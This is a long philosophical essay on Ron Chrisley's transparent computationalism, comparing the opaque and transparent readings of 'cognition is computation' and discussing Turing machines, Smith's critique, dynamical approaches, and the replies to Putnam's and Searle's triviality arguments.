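# Ron Chrisley's transparent computationalism and the nature of computation in cognitive science

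## The claim that cognition is computation, and the dispute over what computation is

Transparent computationalism is a position in the philosophy of cognitive science about how to interpret the claim that cognition is computation. Ron Chrisley, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, proposed it in *Transparent Computationalism*, a paper he wrote in 1999. The abstract distinguishes an opaque reading of the claim, which ties it to our current theory of computation, from a transparent reading, which ties it to whatever theory turns out to describe computation best. The distinction matters only if the current theory might not be the best one.

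Computationalism is the view that cognition is a kind of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that computationalists hold that the mind is literally a computing system, not that it resembles one. They need not hold that it is a programmable, general-purpose machine like a laptop, since most computing systems in the mathematical sense are not programmable. The meaning of their claim therefore depends largely on what a "computing system" is, and the standard account goes back to a device that Alan Turing described in 1936.

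### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

A Turing machine is an abstract device with a tape, a scanner and a table of rules. The tape is an endless line of cells, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. The scanner reads one cell at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. At each step, the rules use the current state and the contents of the scanned cell to determine whether the machine writes a symbol, erases one, or moves one cell left or right, and which state it enters next.

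Here is a complete machine for determining whether a row has an even or odd number of strokes. It starts in the state EVEN, on the leftmost stroke.

| State | Symbol under the scanner | Operation | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | stroke | move right | ODD |
| EVEN | blank | write "E" | STOP |
| ODD | stroke | move right | EVEN |
| ODD | blank | write "O" | STOP |

Suppose the tape holds three strokes. The machine passes the first and goes into ODD, passes the second and returns to EVEN, then passes the third and returns to ODD. When it reaches a blank, it writes "O" and stops. The rules refer only to strokes and blanks, not to numbers. An onlooker interprets the strokes as the number three and the "O" as "odd", but the machine would run the same way if nobody did. A machine for multiplication needs a longer table and has to move back and forth, using the tape as its memory, but it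 has the same kinds of parts.

Turing also proved that a single "universal" machine can mimic any other Turing machine if its tape contains a coded copy of that machine's table. A personal computer can do the same until it runs out of memory.

The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently in the mid-1930s, is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the result in a finite number of steps when followed without error, could be carried out by a human being with only paper and pencil, and demands no insight or ingenuity from that person. Because the last condition is informal, the logician Emil Post treated Church's version as a working hypothesis and objected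 that Church had disguised it as a definition. The evidence for the thesis is still good. Church analysed the same notion in two other ways, which look nothing like Turing's machines, and all three analyses pick out exactly the same functions of positive integers.

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations by rote, and businesses, governments and research establishments employed many thousands of them. The thesis is about what such a person can work out. It does not by itself settle what every physical device can do, and it does not imply that a mind works like a clerk. Using the theory as an account of computation in general, and then of thought, goes beyond what the thesis asserts.

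### Symbols, networks and continuous change

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts first suggested in 1943 that something resembling a Turing machine might be a good model of the mind. Early programs encouraged the idea. The Logic Theorist of 1956 proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and in one case found a simpler proof than theirs.

Hilary Putnam brought the idea into philosophy in 1967 by identifying mental states with machine states, the counterparts of EVEN and ODD above, though his machines moved between states with certain probabilities. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected that a machine has only finitely many states, while a person can in principle entertain an unlimited number of thoughts. They also pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which is hard to explain if each thought is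 a state with no internal structure.

Fodor's remedy was to treat thoughts as symbols in the machine rather than as states of the machine. On this account, the mind stores sentences in a "language of thought" and transforms them by mechanical rules. A finite vocabulary yields endlessly many sentences, and a system that can build one of the two sentences about John and Mary has what it needs to build the other. The view that thinking is the rule-governed manipulation of symbols is known as the classical view.

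No one who holds the classical view takes Turing's formalism as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists departures that classical theorists allow, including finite memory, memory that the processor can reach directly, several processors running at once, and transitions that depend on chance. The result is "Turing-style" computation. The classical view sets no sharp limit on how far a system can depart from Turing's machine and still compute, and two rival approaches made the lack of a limit important.

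Connectionism explains cognition in terms of networks of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit adds up the activity of the units that feed it, multiplied by the weights of the links, and the total determines its own activity. The network learns by changing the weights. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into their past tenses without writing the rule "add -ed" into it. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that such networks do not explain why people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, unless the networks implement a classical symbol system.

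The dynamical approach departs further by explaining cognition through quantities that change together over time, usually with differential equations. In 1995, Tim van Gelder illustrated it with the governor on a steam engine. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and narrow the steam valve, so the engine slows and the arms drop again. An engineer could get the same result from a device that measured the speed, compared it with a target, calculated a correction and then adjusted the valve. In the real governor, the angle of the arms and the speed of the engine influence each other at every moment, without any such sequence of steps. Van Gelder proposed that cognition may be more like the governor than the calculating device, and so may not be computation.

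Whether connectionism or dynamicism rejects computationalism depends on what counts as computation. If computation is the manipulation of discrete symbols by rules, then van Gelder and many connectionists have rejected computationalism. But those who also count analog computation, which works on continuously varying quantities, will say that the dynamicist has only replaced one kind of computation with another.

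*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012), which had circulated since 1993, lists neural networks among the formalisms for computation, alongside Turing machines and Pascal programs. Chalmers arrives at a "minimal computationalism" that is compatible with a very wide variety of empirical approaches to the mind. Eric Dietrich, another defender of computationalism, holds that cognition is the computing of Turing-computable functions, but is just as permissive about mechanisms. Dietrich's thesis does not specify which functions are computed, so it is compatible with detailed theories of cognition that contradict each other.

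Two researchers could thus agree on everything a network does and still disagree about whether it refutes computationalism. The permissive versions are hard to refute, but, as Dietrich grants, the bare thesis predicts almost nothing specific about cognition. Experiments alone cannot resolve the problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that testing a computational theory of anything requires knowing what counts as a computation in a physical system.

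### Smith and the car that is not a computer

The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith had raised this worry in a lecture on 7 June 1984. The lecture was part of a course on 3-Lisp, a programming language Smith had developed. According to Canal-U's *Smith, Brian Cantwell*, 3-Lisp was the first "reflective" language, in which a program can inspect and alter its own workings. The lecture notes survive as Xerox PARC's *The Computational Claim on Mind* (1984).

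Smith reports that people who say the mind is computational, when pressed on what that means, defer to those who work with computers. They typically reply that they don't know exactly, but "it is just like what goes on in a computer". Smith was one of the people they were deferring to, and found this alarming: "if your understanding rests on my understanding, you're in trouble." Without a theory of computation, nobody knows what the claim means. A definition of computation that is too broad makes the claim empty, while one that is too narrow may well make it false and will also keep researchers away from promising ideas.

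The lecture's main example is a joke about Silicon Valley. Smith moves there, tinkers in a garage and invites you to see a revolutionary new computer that calculates trajectories. It turns out to be a large steel object on what look like four wheels. Smith takes out keys, climbs in and drives off.

A car is not a computer, but it is surprisingly hard to say why. Rule-following does not distinguish them, because a car follows rules as reliably as a computer does. Equivalence to a Turing machine does not help either, because Putnam had argued that just about everything is equivalent to some Turing machine. Smith adds that such equivalence concerns only behaviour, that is, which function a device computes, whereas a claim about the mind needs an account of what makes something a computer.

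Smith's own answer concerns how we explain a system. We explain a car in terms of burning gas, pistons, a crankshaft and wheels, none of which stands for anything. We explain a calculator in terms of what its parts stand for, as when we identify one component as the part that divides numbers. Smith calls an electronic fuel injection system a borderline case. We can describe it in volts, but engineers usually take the voltages to represent things like throttle opening, and explain the circuit's design in those terms.

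The notes then apply the same test to the philosopher John Haugeland's rival definition. He defines a digital system as a set of discrete tokens, which can be made of anything, with a starting position and rules for legal moves. His model case is chess. Smith objects that this definition is too broad. The pieces of a Tinker Toy set also join in a fixed number of ways, so every crane a child builds from them would be a computer, and it seems wrong to say that the crane "computes" where to unload a toy truck.

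Smith thinks the definition also leaves out too much. Suppose physics contains processes that no Turing machine could reproduce, and someone builds a device, partly from analog circuits, whose voltages can be set to correspond to any problem about three bodies moving under gravity. Smith expects computationalists to accept this device as a computer, even though it is not digital. This case is weaker than the first because it depends on an assumption about physics that Smith admits nobody had established.

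Smith's positive account also has a gap, which Smith acknowledges, because it relies on interpretation without defining it. Smith says only that the notion must be narrower than the one we use when we "interpret" a steering wheel as the thing that turns the car. Smith has in mind the relation between language and the situations it is about. The car example shows roughly where the boundary should fall but gives no rule for drawing it, and Smith did not want to rest much on "arm-chair philosophising about automobiles" anyway. According to the Xerox PARC notes, the real test of a theory is whether it can reconstruct what experts in computing do and the concepts they use, such as program, compiler and data structure. Smith here treats expert practice as evidence for a theory, whereas the deference Smith had just complained about treated it as a substitute for one.

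### Three criteria, and a new computationalism

Smith later turned these demands into three criteria, in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) and a 2002 chapter. Fresco (2008) goes through them in *An Analysis of the Criteria for Evaluating Adequate Theories of Computation*.

The empirical criterion is that a theory must do justice to "computation in the wild", the machines, networks and techniques that people build and use. It should be able to explain an ordinary word processor, including how people construct and maintain it. The conceptual criterion is that the theory must explain the concepts it relies on, such as algorithm, interpretation and semantics. This guards against circularity, since many accounts define computation in terms of representation, while many philosophers hope to explain representation in terms of computation. The cognitive criterion is that the theory must give computationalism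 a solid foundation, whether or not computationalism proves true. If minds compute, then theorizing is itself computing, so a theory of computation must also apply to the person devising it.

Smith found that every existing account of computation failed. The University at Buffalo's *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"* (2010), a set of teaching notes by William Rapaport, lists these accounts, which include effective computability, the execution of algorithms, digital state machines, information processing and formal symbol manipulation. Smith then concluded that computers do not form a natural kind and that there can be no theory of computation.

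Critics have found this excessive. Fresco argues that the failure of past theories is a reason to try another, as in any science, and that an account could follow family resemblances among computing devices instead of seeking one essence. Fresco also thinks the cognitive criterion misplaces the burden of proof, because computationalists must show that minds work as computers do. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objects more bluntly in *The Coming of "The Age of Significance"?*. Smith denied that computability theory, the mathematics that grew out of Turing's and Church's work, is a theory of computation, but Piccinini calls it the deepest and most important body of knowledge we have on the subject. Piccinini also applies Smith's own complaint to Smith's account, arguing that if computers are simply "meaningful material systems", then paintings and DVD players seem to be computers too.

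These objections count against Smith's pessimism more than against the observation behind it, that there was no agreed account of what makes a physical thing a computer. There still isn't one, and Shagrir reports in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that scholars still offer very different accounts of why laptops and nervous systems compute while stomachs and hurricanes do not.

Chrisley came to the problem with close links to Smith. Robohub's *Ron Chrisley* lists a 1997 Oxford doctorate, a readership in philosophy at Sussex, and an early internship at Xerox PARC, the laboratory whose archive holds Smith's lecture. In *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* (1994), Chrisley argued against Putnam's claim that every ordinary physical system realizes every computation. The paper draws on conversations with Smith and cites Smith's work as an attempt to correct the purely formal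 theory. Like Smith, Chrisley appeals to practice, arguing that a richer notion of computation may conflict with current theory but is not foreign to the everyday notion used in computing.

By about 2000 this line of thought was called the "new computationalism". Critics had complained that a theory framed in abstract, syntactic terms ignores time, the body and the surrounding world. According to the publisher's description of Scheutz (2002), *Computationalism: New Directions*, which includes a chapter by Smith, real computers have to cope with embodiment, interaction, physical implementation and meaning just as minds do. Computationalists should therefore revise their account of computation and keep computationalism. Chrisley's 1999 paper appeared in *New Computationalism* (Academia), an earlier collection on the same theme that Matthias Scheutz also edited. Chrisley dates the collection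 to 2000, but the bookseller Schweitzer lists it as 2001.

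## The opaque and transparent readings of the claim

Chrisley took the words "opaque" and "transparent" from the philosophy of language, where W. V. Quine had made them standard. Suppose Maya is looking for the owner of a blue car because its lights are on. The owner is her dentist, but she doesn't know that. The claim "Maya is looking for her dentist" is false on the opaque reading, which depends on Maya's description of the person, because she thinks of them only as the car's owner. It is true on the transparent reading, which depends only on who the person is.

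For computationalism, the description is a theory. On the opaque reading of "cognition is computation", computation is whatever our current computational theory describes, and cognition is best understood in terms of that theory. On the transparent reading, cognition is best understood in terms of whatever theory turns out to be the best account of computation. Chrisley had published the distinction in nearly the same words a year before writing *Transparent Computationalism*, in *What might dynamical intentionality be, if not computation?* (1998), a commentary on van Gelder's dynamical approach.

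The current theory Chrisley has in mind there is the formal one, according to which a computation consists of operations on symbols or states that differ only in form. The machine that sorts rows of strokes into even and odd performs a computation in this sense.

### What would refute each reading

Both readings are claims about which theory will explain cognition best. The opaque reading is false if any other theory explains cognition better than the current theory of computation does. The transparent reading is false if the theory that best explains computers does not also best explain cognition. Either reading can therefore be true while the other is false.

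| Best theory of computers | Best theory of cognition | Opaque reading | Transparent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| the current theory | the current theory | true | true |
| a new theory | the same new theory | false | true |
| the current theory | a different theory | false | false |
| a new theory | the current theory | true | false |

Chrisley is interested in the case where one new theory explains both. In the last row, which is odd but possible, minds would turn out to be formal symbol manipulators and laptops would not. The transparent reading therefore makes a prediction about computers that the opaque reading does not, so it is not just a more cautious version of the opaque one.

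### The argument in steps

Chrisley's 1998 commentary gives the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four steps.

1. People meet computation in practice, in machines that they design, program and repair, whether or not they have a good theory of it.
2. The current theory is an attempt to explain those machines, and it may be incomplete or wrong.
3. Suppose researchers find that cognition has some feature that the theory leaves out.
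4. If working computers have that feature too, the theory fails for computers as well as for minds. The finding is then a reason to replace the theory, and computationalism survives.

The argument depends on the "if" in step 4. For example, critics object that thinking happens in real time, while a Turing machine's steps have an order but no duration. But the controller for a car's antilock brakes also has to work in real time, and it has failed if it calculates the right pressure a second too late. Computer scientists do count the steps a program needs, but that count doesn't give the time in milliseconds. So the objection from timing might well expose a gap in the theory of computers. If, however, memory depended on the chemistry of particular hormones in a way that no computer's operation does, this would count against the transparent reading as well as the opaque one.

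Chrisley holds a stronger view than step 2 requires, namely that formal notions of computation are inadequate accounts of actual computing, and cites Smith's work on "computation in the wild" in support. But Chrisley concedes in the commentary that nobody had yet produced a theory to replace them.

### The governor under both readings

The title of Chrisley's commentary plays on that of van Gelder's 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, whose main example was the steam-engine governor. By 1998 van Gelder had made the contrast with computation more exact. A digital computer, in van Gelder's sense, moves between discrete states in discrete steps fixed by an algorithm, and its states and behaviour can be systematically interpreted as being about something. The governor fails most of these conditions, because the angle of its arms changes continuously, can take any value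 within a range, and isn't set by following a list of instructions.

The governor is only an analogy until someone shows that people work in a similar way. One of van Gelder's examples is the psychologist Scott Kelso's work on finger-wagging. People who wag both index fingers slowly can keep them either in phase or in alternation. As they speed up, the alternating pattern breaks down and only the in-phase pattern remains stable. The standard model has a single variable, φ, the difference in phase between the two fingers:

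dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

The in-phase pattern is at φ = 0 and the alternating pattern is at φ = π. Near π, a small deviation ε changes at the rate (a − 4b)ε, so it shrinks when b is more than a quarter of a and grows when b is less. Faster wagging corresponds to a smaller ratio of b to a. The fingers switch patterns when the ratio drops below a quarter, and nothing in the model resembles an instruction to switch.

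If enough of cognition works like this, the opaque reading is false. A digital computer can simulate the fingers, but that doesn't make them a digital computer. As van Gelder points out, a computer can also calculate the motions of the planets, and the solar system is not a digital computer. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) discusses a newer argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (not the Smith of 3-Lisp). They start from the fact that many dynamical systems are difficult or impossible to model accurately, because nobody can solve the equations exactly and small differences at the start become large ones later. But whether we can model a system on a computer doesn't determine whether the system itself is computing.

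On the transparent reading, whether the governor computes depends on whether the best theory of computation will cover it. It may turn out that real computers work partly through continuous interaction with their surroundings, in which case governors may compute, and van Gelder has described a neglected kind of computation. If the best theory instead requires discrete states, governors don't compute, and a mind that worked like one would refute the transparent reading too. Studying the governor more closely would not settle the question, because the answer depends on what we learn about computers.

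Chrisley himself states part of this neutrality. Van Gelder had allowed that dynamical systems can compute in a broad sense, and opposed only the claim that minds are digital computers. Chrisley builds on this concession. He agrees that there is an open empirical question, but takes it to be which kind of computation best characterizes natural minds. Extending the neutrality to connectionism is an inference, since the commentary discusses only digital and dynamical systems, but it is a small one, because van Gelder counts connectionist networks among the dynamical models. Leaving the question open does not commit Chrisley to pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system computes. He rejects that view in *In defense of transparent computationalism* (2006), a summary of a conference talk.

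Van Gelder replied that Chrisley had not pointed to any worked-out alternative to the formal account, so the formal account was still the right target. That is reasonable advice for a scientist choosing what to test in 1998, but it does not answer Chrisley's logical point. Van Gelder's original article had partly conceded that point by saying that a better understanding of computing would require reconsidering how the two hypotheses relate.

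### Circularity

Chrisley defended the distinction in 1999 against charges of circularity and of changing the subject. The abstract includes these charges but not his replies, though the distinction itself suggests how he could answer them.

The transparent reading explains "computation" as whatever the best theory of computation describes, and the simplest version of the circularity charge is that this uses the word to explain itself. This version is weak because someone who can point to computers can ask for the best theory of them without first defining "computation". Chemists could likewise ask what gold was before they had a theory of atoms, because they had samples of it.

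A better version of the objection starts from the examples of computation. The original computers were clerks with pencil and paper. *The Cognitive Basis of Computation*, by Hutto, Myin and colleagues, opens with Turing's remark that computing is normally done by writing symbols on paper, and its title reverses the usual order of explanation, in which computation is the basis of cognition. If the original example of computing is a person thinking, then explaining thinking as computing explains it by a special case of itself. The transparent reading looks especially vulnerable to this objection because it has no definition of computation and relies entirely on examples.

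The best reply is to leave people out of the examples. A researcher can begin with payroll systems, compilers and phones, develop the best theory of those, and only then ask whether it also explains minds. If it does, that would be a discovery. This works as long as the finished theory does not itself rely on minds. Chrisley still has to show that it does not, because he thinks a computation must have meaning. If the symbols in a machine have meaning only because people interpret them, the theory relies on minds and the argument is circular again.

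### Changing the subject

Critics can also complain that "computation" has had an exact meaning since 1936, and that this meaning made computationalism exciting. Turing had shown how a mechanism with no understanding could carry out any procedure that a clerk could. Someone who now says that minds compute, but perhaps not in Turing's sense, is no longer making the original claim, they would say. Many models in cognitive science, such as those built in the Soar framework, also fit the standard account of digital computation, as van Gelder notes, and the people who built them were not waiting for a better theory.

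Around 1750 Benjamin Franklin argued that lightning is electricity, which he believed was a single fluid that flowed from bodies with too much of it to bodies with too little. Physicists later gave up the fluid in favour of charged particles and fields. Hardly anyone thinks this refuted Franklin's claim, as it would have if the claim had meant that lightning was what the fluid theory described, because the later theory explains the same sparks and charged jars that Franklin experimented with. A future theory of computation would likewise still be about computation if it explained the same machines. Turing's theorems would still be true, and the dispute would only be over how much they explain about physical computers.

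This seems to me to answer the charge about meaning but not the one about evidence.

The old theory's reasons for believing computationalism do not automatically carry over to a new theory. Chalmers, for example, takes Turing's key contribution to be a universal formal account of mechanism, which gives us good reason to think that computation can do almost anything a mechanism can do. Anyone who gives up Turing's account as the theory of computation needs another reason to expect that minds compute.

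One of the older reasons was doubtful anyway. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, argued that intelligence needs the flexibility of a universal machine. Miłkowski (2018), in *From Computer Metaphor to Computational Modeling*, replies that no physical computer is literally universal, because its memory is finite, and that human behaviour is very flexible but not infinitely so. Universal computation is neither necessary nor sufficient for human flexibility.

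### Testing a claim about a future theory

The transparent reading is hard to test because it is a claim about a theory of computation that nobody has written. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a key task for computationalists is to explain what they mean when they say that the mind "computes", and the transparent reading postpones that task. Until the theory is written, defenders of the reading can attribute any awkward result to flaws in the current theory.

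Van Gelder faced a similar complaint about the dynamical hypothesis and answered that such a broad hypothesis makes one major prediction, that our best accounts of cognition will be dynamical in the long run. It fails if researchers give up on dynamical models after an extensive trial. A transparent computationalist can similarly predict that research on computers and research on minds will arrive at the same theory, but this test has to wait for both, and neither is close to finished. Until then, researchers can use the practical test in step 4. Whenever they find something that cognition depends on, they can ask whether working computers depend on it too.

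That test requires some agreement on which things are computers. Chrisley points to the machines of Silicon Valley, much as Smith appealed to the practice of experts. This settles the easy cases, but engineers keep building new kinds of machine. If a company began selling governors as "analog computers", and minds turned out to work like governors, the transparent reading might become true only because of the company's choice of label. One safeguard is to choose clear examples of computers before looking at minds, then use the theory of those examples to decide the doubtful cases.

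The safeguard fails if the clear examples have nothing deep in common, as Smith came to believe. If Smith is right, there is no best theory of computation for the transparent reading to refer to. Philosophers are still far from agreeing on one. Maley reports in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that the current orthodox view is that representation is essential to computation, and argues that Piccinini's attempt to explain computation without it fails.

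Computational models can be useful whether or not either of Chrisley's readings is true, if the account of explanation in Richmond's *How Computation Explains* succeeds. Richmond treats computational cognitive science as the study of the brain with methods and ideas borrowed from computing. Philosophers have usually assumed that the resulting explanations need a foundation in the metaphysics of computation, and Richmond offers an alternative to that approach.

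### Two other ways to be broad

Chalmers's minimal computationalism is also compatible with connectionist and dynamical research, but for a different reason. Chalmers uses a single formalism, the combinatorial-state automaton, that is general enough to describe almost any mechanism. Its overall state is a list of components, each with finitely many possible values. A rule for each component determines its next value from the whole previous list and any input. The even-or-odd machine, for example, starts on three strokes in this state:

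[EVEN; stroke + scanner, stroke, stroke, blank]

One step later, its state is:

[ODD; stroke, stroke + scanner, stroke, blank]

A neural network fits the same format, with a component for each unit's activity. For the governor, one could record the arm angle and engine speed to several decimal places and update them in short time steps. Chalmers argues that such a description can be as accurate as anyone needs, because background noise in the brain would swamp any effect of the tenth decimal place. He also allows continuous formalisms where they give a more natural explanation, and regards whether to call them computational as largely a matter of terminology.

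A computational description alone does not make computation important. Digestion has such a description, but a workstation running the same computation would not digest anything. Chalmers claims that cognition is different, because any system with the right computational structure would have a mind.

In Chrisley's terms, Chalmers's view looks like an opaque reading with a very wide theory of computation. Chalmers says it would be refuted by noncomputable laws of physics that make a difference to cognition, cognitive capacities that depend on infinitely precise quantities, or a non-physical substance whose workings are not computable. The transparent reading could survive the first of these if engineers could build computers that exploited the same physics. Chrisley is willing to defend this kind of response, and argued in 2006 that Gödel-style arguments count against the Church–Turing thesis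 rather than against artificial intelligence. But the transparent reading might also turn out narrower than Chalmers's view, which does not require computations to have meaning.

Miłkowski allows for change in computationalism by treating it as a research tradition rather than a theory. In the philosopher Larry Laudan's sense, a research tradition is a family of theories with shared commitments, which can themselves change over time. Computationalism's commitments are that nervous systems are computational and that cognition requires information processing. Miłkowski grants that these are too abstract to predict almost anything non-trivial about brains, so the tradition has to be judged by its models. J. Z. Young's early models of memory, which grew out of research on octopuses and their relatives, were largely speculative. Miłkowski contrasts them with the large-scale brain model that Chris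 Eliasmith and colleagues published in 2012, as an example of modelling that can offer new predictions as well as fit the evidence.

This gives researchers something to test now, which the transparent reading alone does not. But Miłkowski relies on a mechanistic account of computation, of the kind that Maley attacks, rather than leaving the nature of computation open. The standard of success also differs. If a tradition kept producing better models of the brain for decades while the best theory of laptops developed in another direction, Miłkowski could still call that progress, but Chrisley's transparent claim would be false.

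## What Chrisley thinks a theory of computation must include

On either reading, computationalism is worth arguing about only if it matters which computation a system carries out. If every object carried out every computation, a scientist who discovered the brain's program would have discovered something equally true of a brick. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that ordinary objects do carry out every computation, and John Searle argued in 1990 and 1992 that computation depends on an observer. Chrisley answered both in his 1994 paper, and in doing so described what he thought the formal theory of computation omits.

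### Putnam's theorem

Putnam claims that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a device with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. An open system is an object exposed to outside influences, as nearly everything is.

Take an automaton that simply alternates between two states, A and B, and a brick wall between 12:00 and 12:07. The wall is never quite still, since its temperature and the fields passing through it keep changing. Putnam's method is to divide the time into seven intervals. The range of physical states that the wall passes through in the first interval is s1, the range for the second is s2, and so on. He then labels the ranges:

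| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical states of the wall | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| State of the automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

So A means "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and B means "s2 or s4 or s6". With these definitions the wall goes through the sequence ABABABA. It would go through AAABBBB just as well if A meant "s1 or s2 or s3" and B meant the rest.

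The seven ranges must not overlap. If the wall returned in the fourth minute to a state from the third, it would be in A and B at once. Putnam therefore assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same state twice. He supports a closely related step in the proof with an argument about clocks. Every object receives signals from natural clocks, such as the solar system or decaying atoms, and nothing can shield it from their gravity. Putnam pictures these signals as images of a clock face on the object's surface and inside it. An object with "12" on its surface and "11" just beneath would have a sudden jump in its electromagnetic or gravitational field, which his physical assumptions rule out. The inside must therefore change in step with the surface. Putnam concludes that, given the conditions at the surface, being in A causes the wall to go into B.

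### Causes and predictions

Chrisley's best reply, which does not depend on the physics, is that computational descriptions are supposed to predict and explain, and Putnam's only describe. Putnam can list the states that make up A only after the wall has been through them. If someone asks what the wall will do next, he can answer "B", but B will then have to include whatever state the wall turns out to be in. An engineer who knows which voltages correspond to EVEN and ODD in a machine for sorting strokes can say in advance that the machine, in ODD and scanning a stroke, will go into EVEN, and which voltage to look for.

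Predictions of this kind rely on one state causing the next. Suppose a computer screen shows an animation of a Turing machine's states in the right order. Chrisley says that the screen depicts a Turing machine but isn't one, because the picture of one state does not produce the picture of the next. The electronics behind the screen produce both. A reviewer of the paper objected that the voltages in the electronics are only depictions too. Chrisley answered that if nothing in the computer causally realized the Turing machine's states, it would be a fluke that anyone could reliably get the computer to simulate the machine.

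Putnam did claim a causal connection, but in a weak sense. In his example, a man drops a stone on a glass and his face twitches at the same moment. If the man twitches only when he drops the stone, someone who knows all the physics can predict the broken glass from the twitch as well as from the drop. Putnam's sense of "cause" does not distinguish the twitch from the drop. Chrisley replies that this shows at most that computation is as common as causation, so people who keep the ordinary difference between a cause and a coincidence won't see computation everywhere. He admits that a full account of the ordinary notion of causation may be a long time coming, so this part of his reply depends on an unfinished theory.

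The clock argument also has a gap. It shows that every object is in a new state at each moment only if every object counts the signals it receives, without limit, or every signal carries its absolute time. But a flip-flop, which switches between two states at each pulse, returns to its original state after two pulses. Signals can also decay, meet an obstacle or cancel each other out. These problems leave Putnam's assumption unsupported but don't refute it, since real walls may well differ slightly from one moment to the next. The objection about prediction applies even if they do.

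Chalmers (1996), another defender of computationalism, likewise argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of realization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires separate parts of the physical system to correspond to separate parts of the automaton, as well as the right causal relations.

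### Inputs, outputs and a steel ball

Putnam's proof, as he acknowledges, covers only automata without inputs or outputs. But computers take in keystrokes and camera signals, and drive screens and robot arms. Putnam could count the condition of a wall's surface as both input and output, but then nothing distinguishes one from the other. Chrisley insists on specifying in advance what counts as each. If the output has to be a character on a video display, Chrisley's office wall does not realize the automaton, because changes in the wall make no difference to the display.

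Putnam concedes this but holds that, among objects with the right inputs and outputs, anything that behaves as if it fits a description does fit it. Chrisley objects by comparing two systems. One is a program that calculates spacecraft trajectories and has been run three times, on inputs a, b and c, giving x, y and z. The other is a lookup table that contains only those three pairs of inputs and outputs. Given a fourth input, the program would calculate another trajectory, but the table would have no entry for it. Yet on Putnam's view the two do not differ computationally, which suits his wider aim of showing that the computational view of mind collapses into behaviourism, on which only outward behaviour matters.

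Chrisley uses an example to show why complexity matters. He imagines claiming that a steel ball is running Mycin, an expert system for medical diagnosis. Asked to prove it, he matches each of the program's states with some strange combination of states of the ball. Written down, the matching takes up a thousand times more disk space than Mycin. He can use this matching to say how Mycin would answer any query, but the ball contributes nothing, so Chrisley concludes that he would be implementing Mycin and the ball would not.

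Chrisley does not say how complex an interpretation can be before it becomes illegitimate. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini have since proposed a more exact requirement in their 2024 book, which Kersten reviews in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* (2026). Each physical state must carry the same amount of information as the computational state it corresponds to, so that anyone who knows the physical state can work out the course of the computation. They use this requirement to reject an argument that every system performs every computation. The steel ball would presumably fail it too, since the information about Mycin is all in the matching.

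### Searle's observer

Searle had used his Chinese room argument to claim that manipulating symbols is not enough to produce meaning. He later argued that a thing's physical properties are not enough to make its states symbols. He accepted that a causal notion of computation might avoid the conclusion that every object runs every program. But he objected that a thing computes only because someone assigns symbols to its states, and that a science of the mind can't be based on such an assignment.

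Chrisley answers that being interpreted is different from being interpretable. Whether anyone treats an object as a particular 25-state Turing machine depends on observers, but whether anyone could do so under strict enough rules also depends on the object. Many objects would qualify and vastly more would not, so the ones that qualify have something objective in common. Similarly, calling a stone "too heavy for a child to lift" describes the stone, even though the description mentions children.

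Chrisley also responds to a worry he gathered from conversations with Searle, that a brain carries out many computations at once and only an observer can choose the one that matters. He replies that most of these computations may have no bearing on the mind. For example, every object realizes a one-state automaton, and nothing thinks because of that. If several computations do matter, the resulting mental states may be compatible, as when someone is happy that today is Friday and believes it is raining.

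Philosophers still disagree about this. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) sides with Searle, arguing that physical facts alone do not settle how to divide a system into states, where to draw its boundary or how to interpret it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) argues that only the labels depend on observers. Engineers choose which voltage to call "1", but the effect of one unit in a neural network on the next is the same whatever anyone calls it. Similarly, physiologists can describe a heart as a pump or as an endocrine organ without changing the heart. This argument answers the worry about labels, but it is less successful with the worry about dividing a system into states, because two people who agree on every cause and effect may still group the physical states differently.

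### What practice has and the theory lacks

Chrisley also considers what would follow if Putnam were right. People would still find it useful to explain a Macintosh, but not a wall, in computational terms. If usefulness affects which descriptions are warranted, they could justifiably call the Macintosh a computer and not the wall. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* similarly argues that, given certain assumptions about how people ascribe computations, computation keeps its role in science even if every physical system carries out every computation.

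This fallback protects computer science better than it protects computationalism. Whether someone believes it is raining should not depend on whether anybody finds it useful to say they do, and Chrisley wants to keep mental states independent of observers. The case for computationalism therefore has to rest on his earlier replies.

Those replies draw on causes and on inputs and outputs in the actual world, which Turing's theory leaves out. Chrisley admits this in the paper's last section, "Formal Computation: Meaningful, but Inadequate". He agrees with Putnam and Searle that a completely formal, non-causal notion of computation is no use to cognitive science, but thinks they are wrong to suppose that it is the only notion available. People who work with computers already take causes and surroundings for granted, and the job of theorists is to spell out such assumptions and find any that nobody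 has noticed yet. He also warns against discarding the formal theories, because a mature theory may still depend on them.

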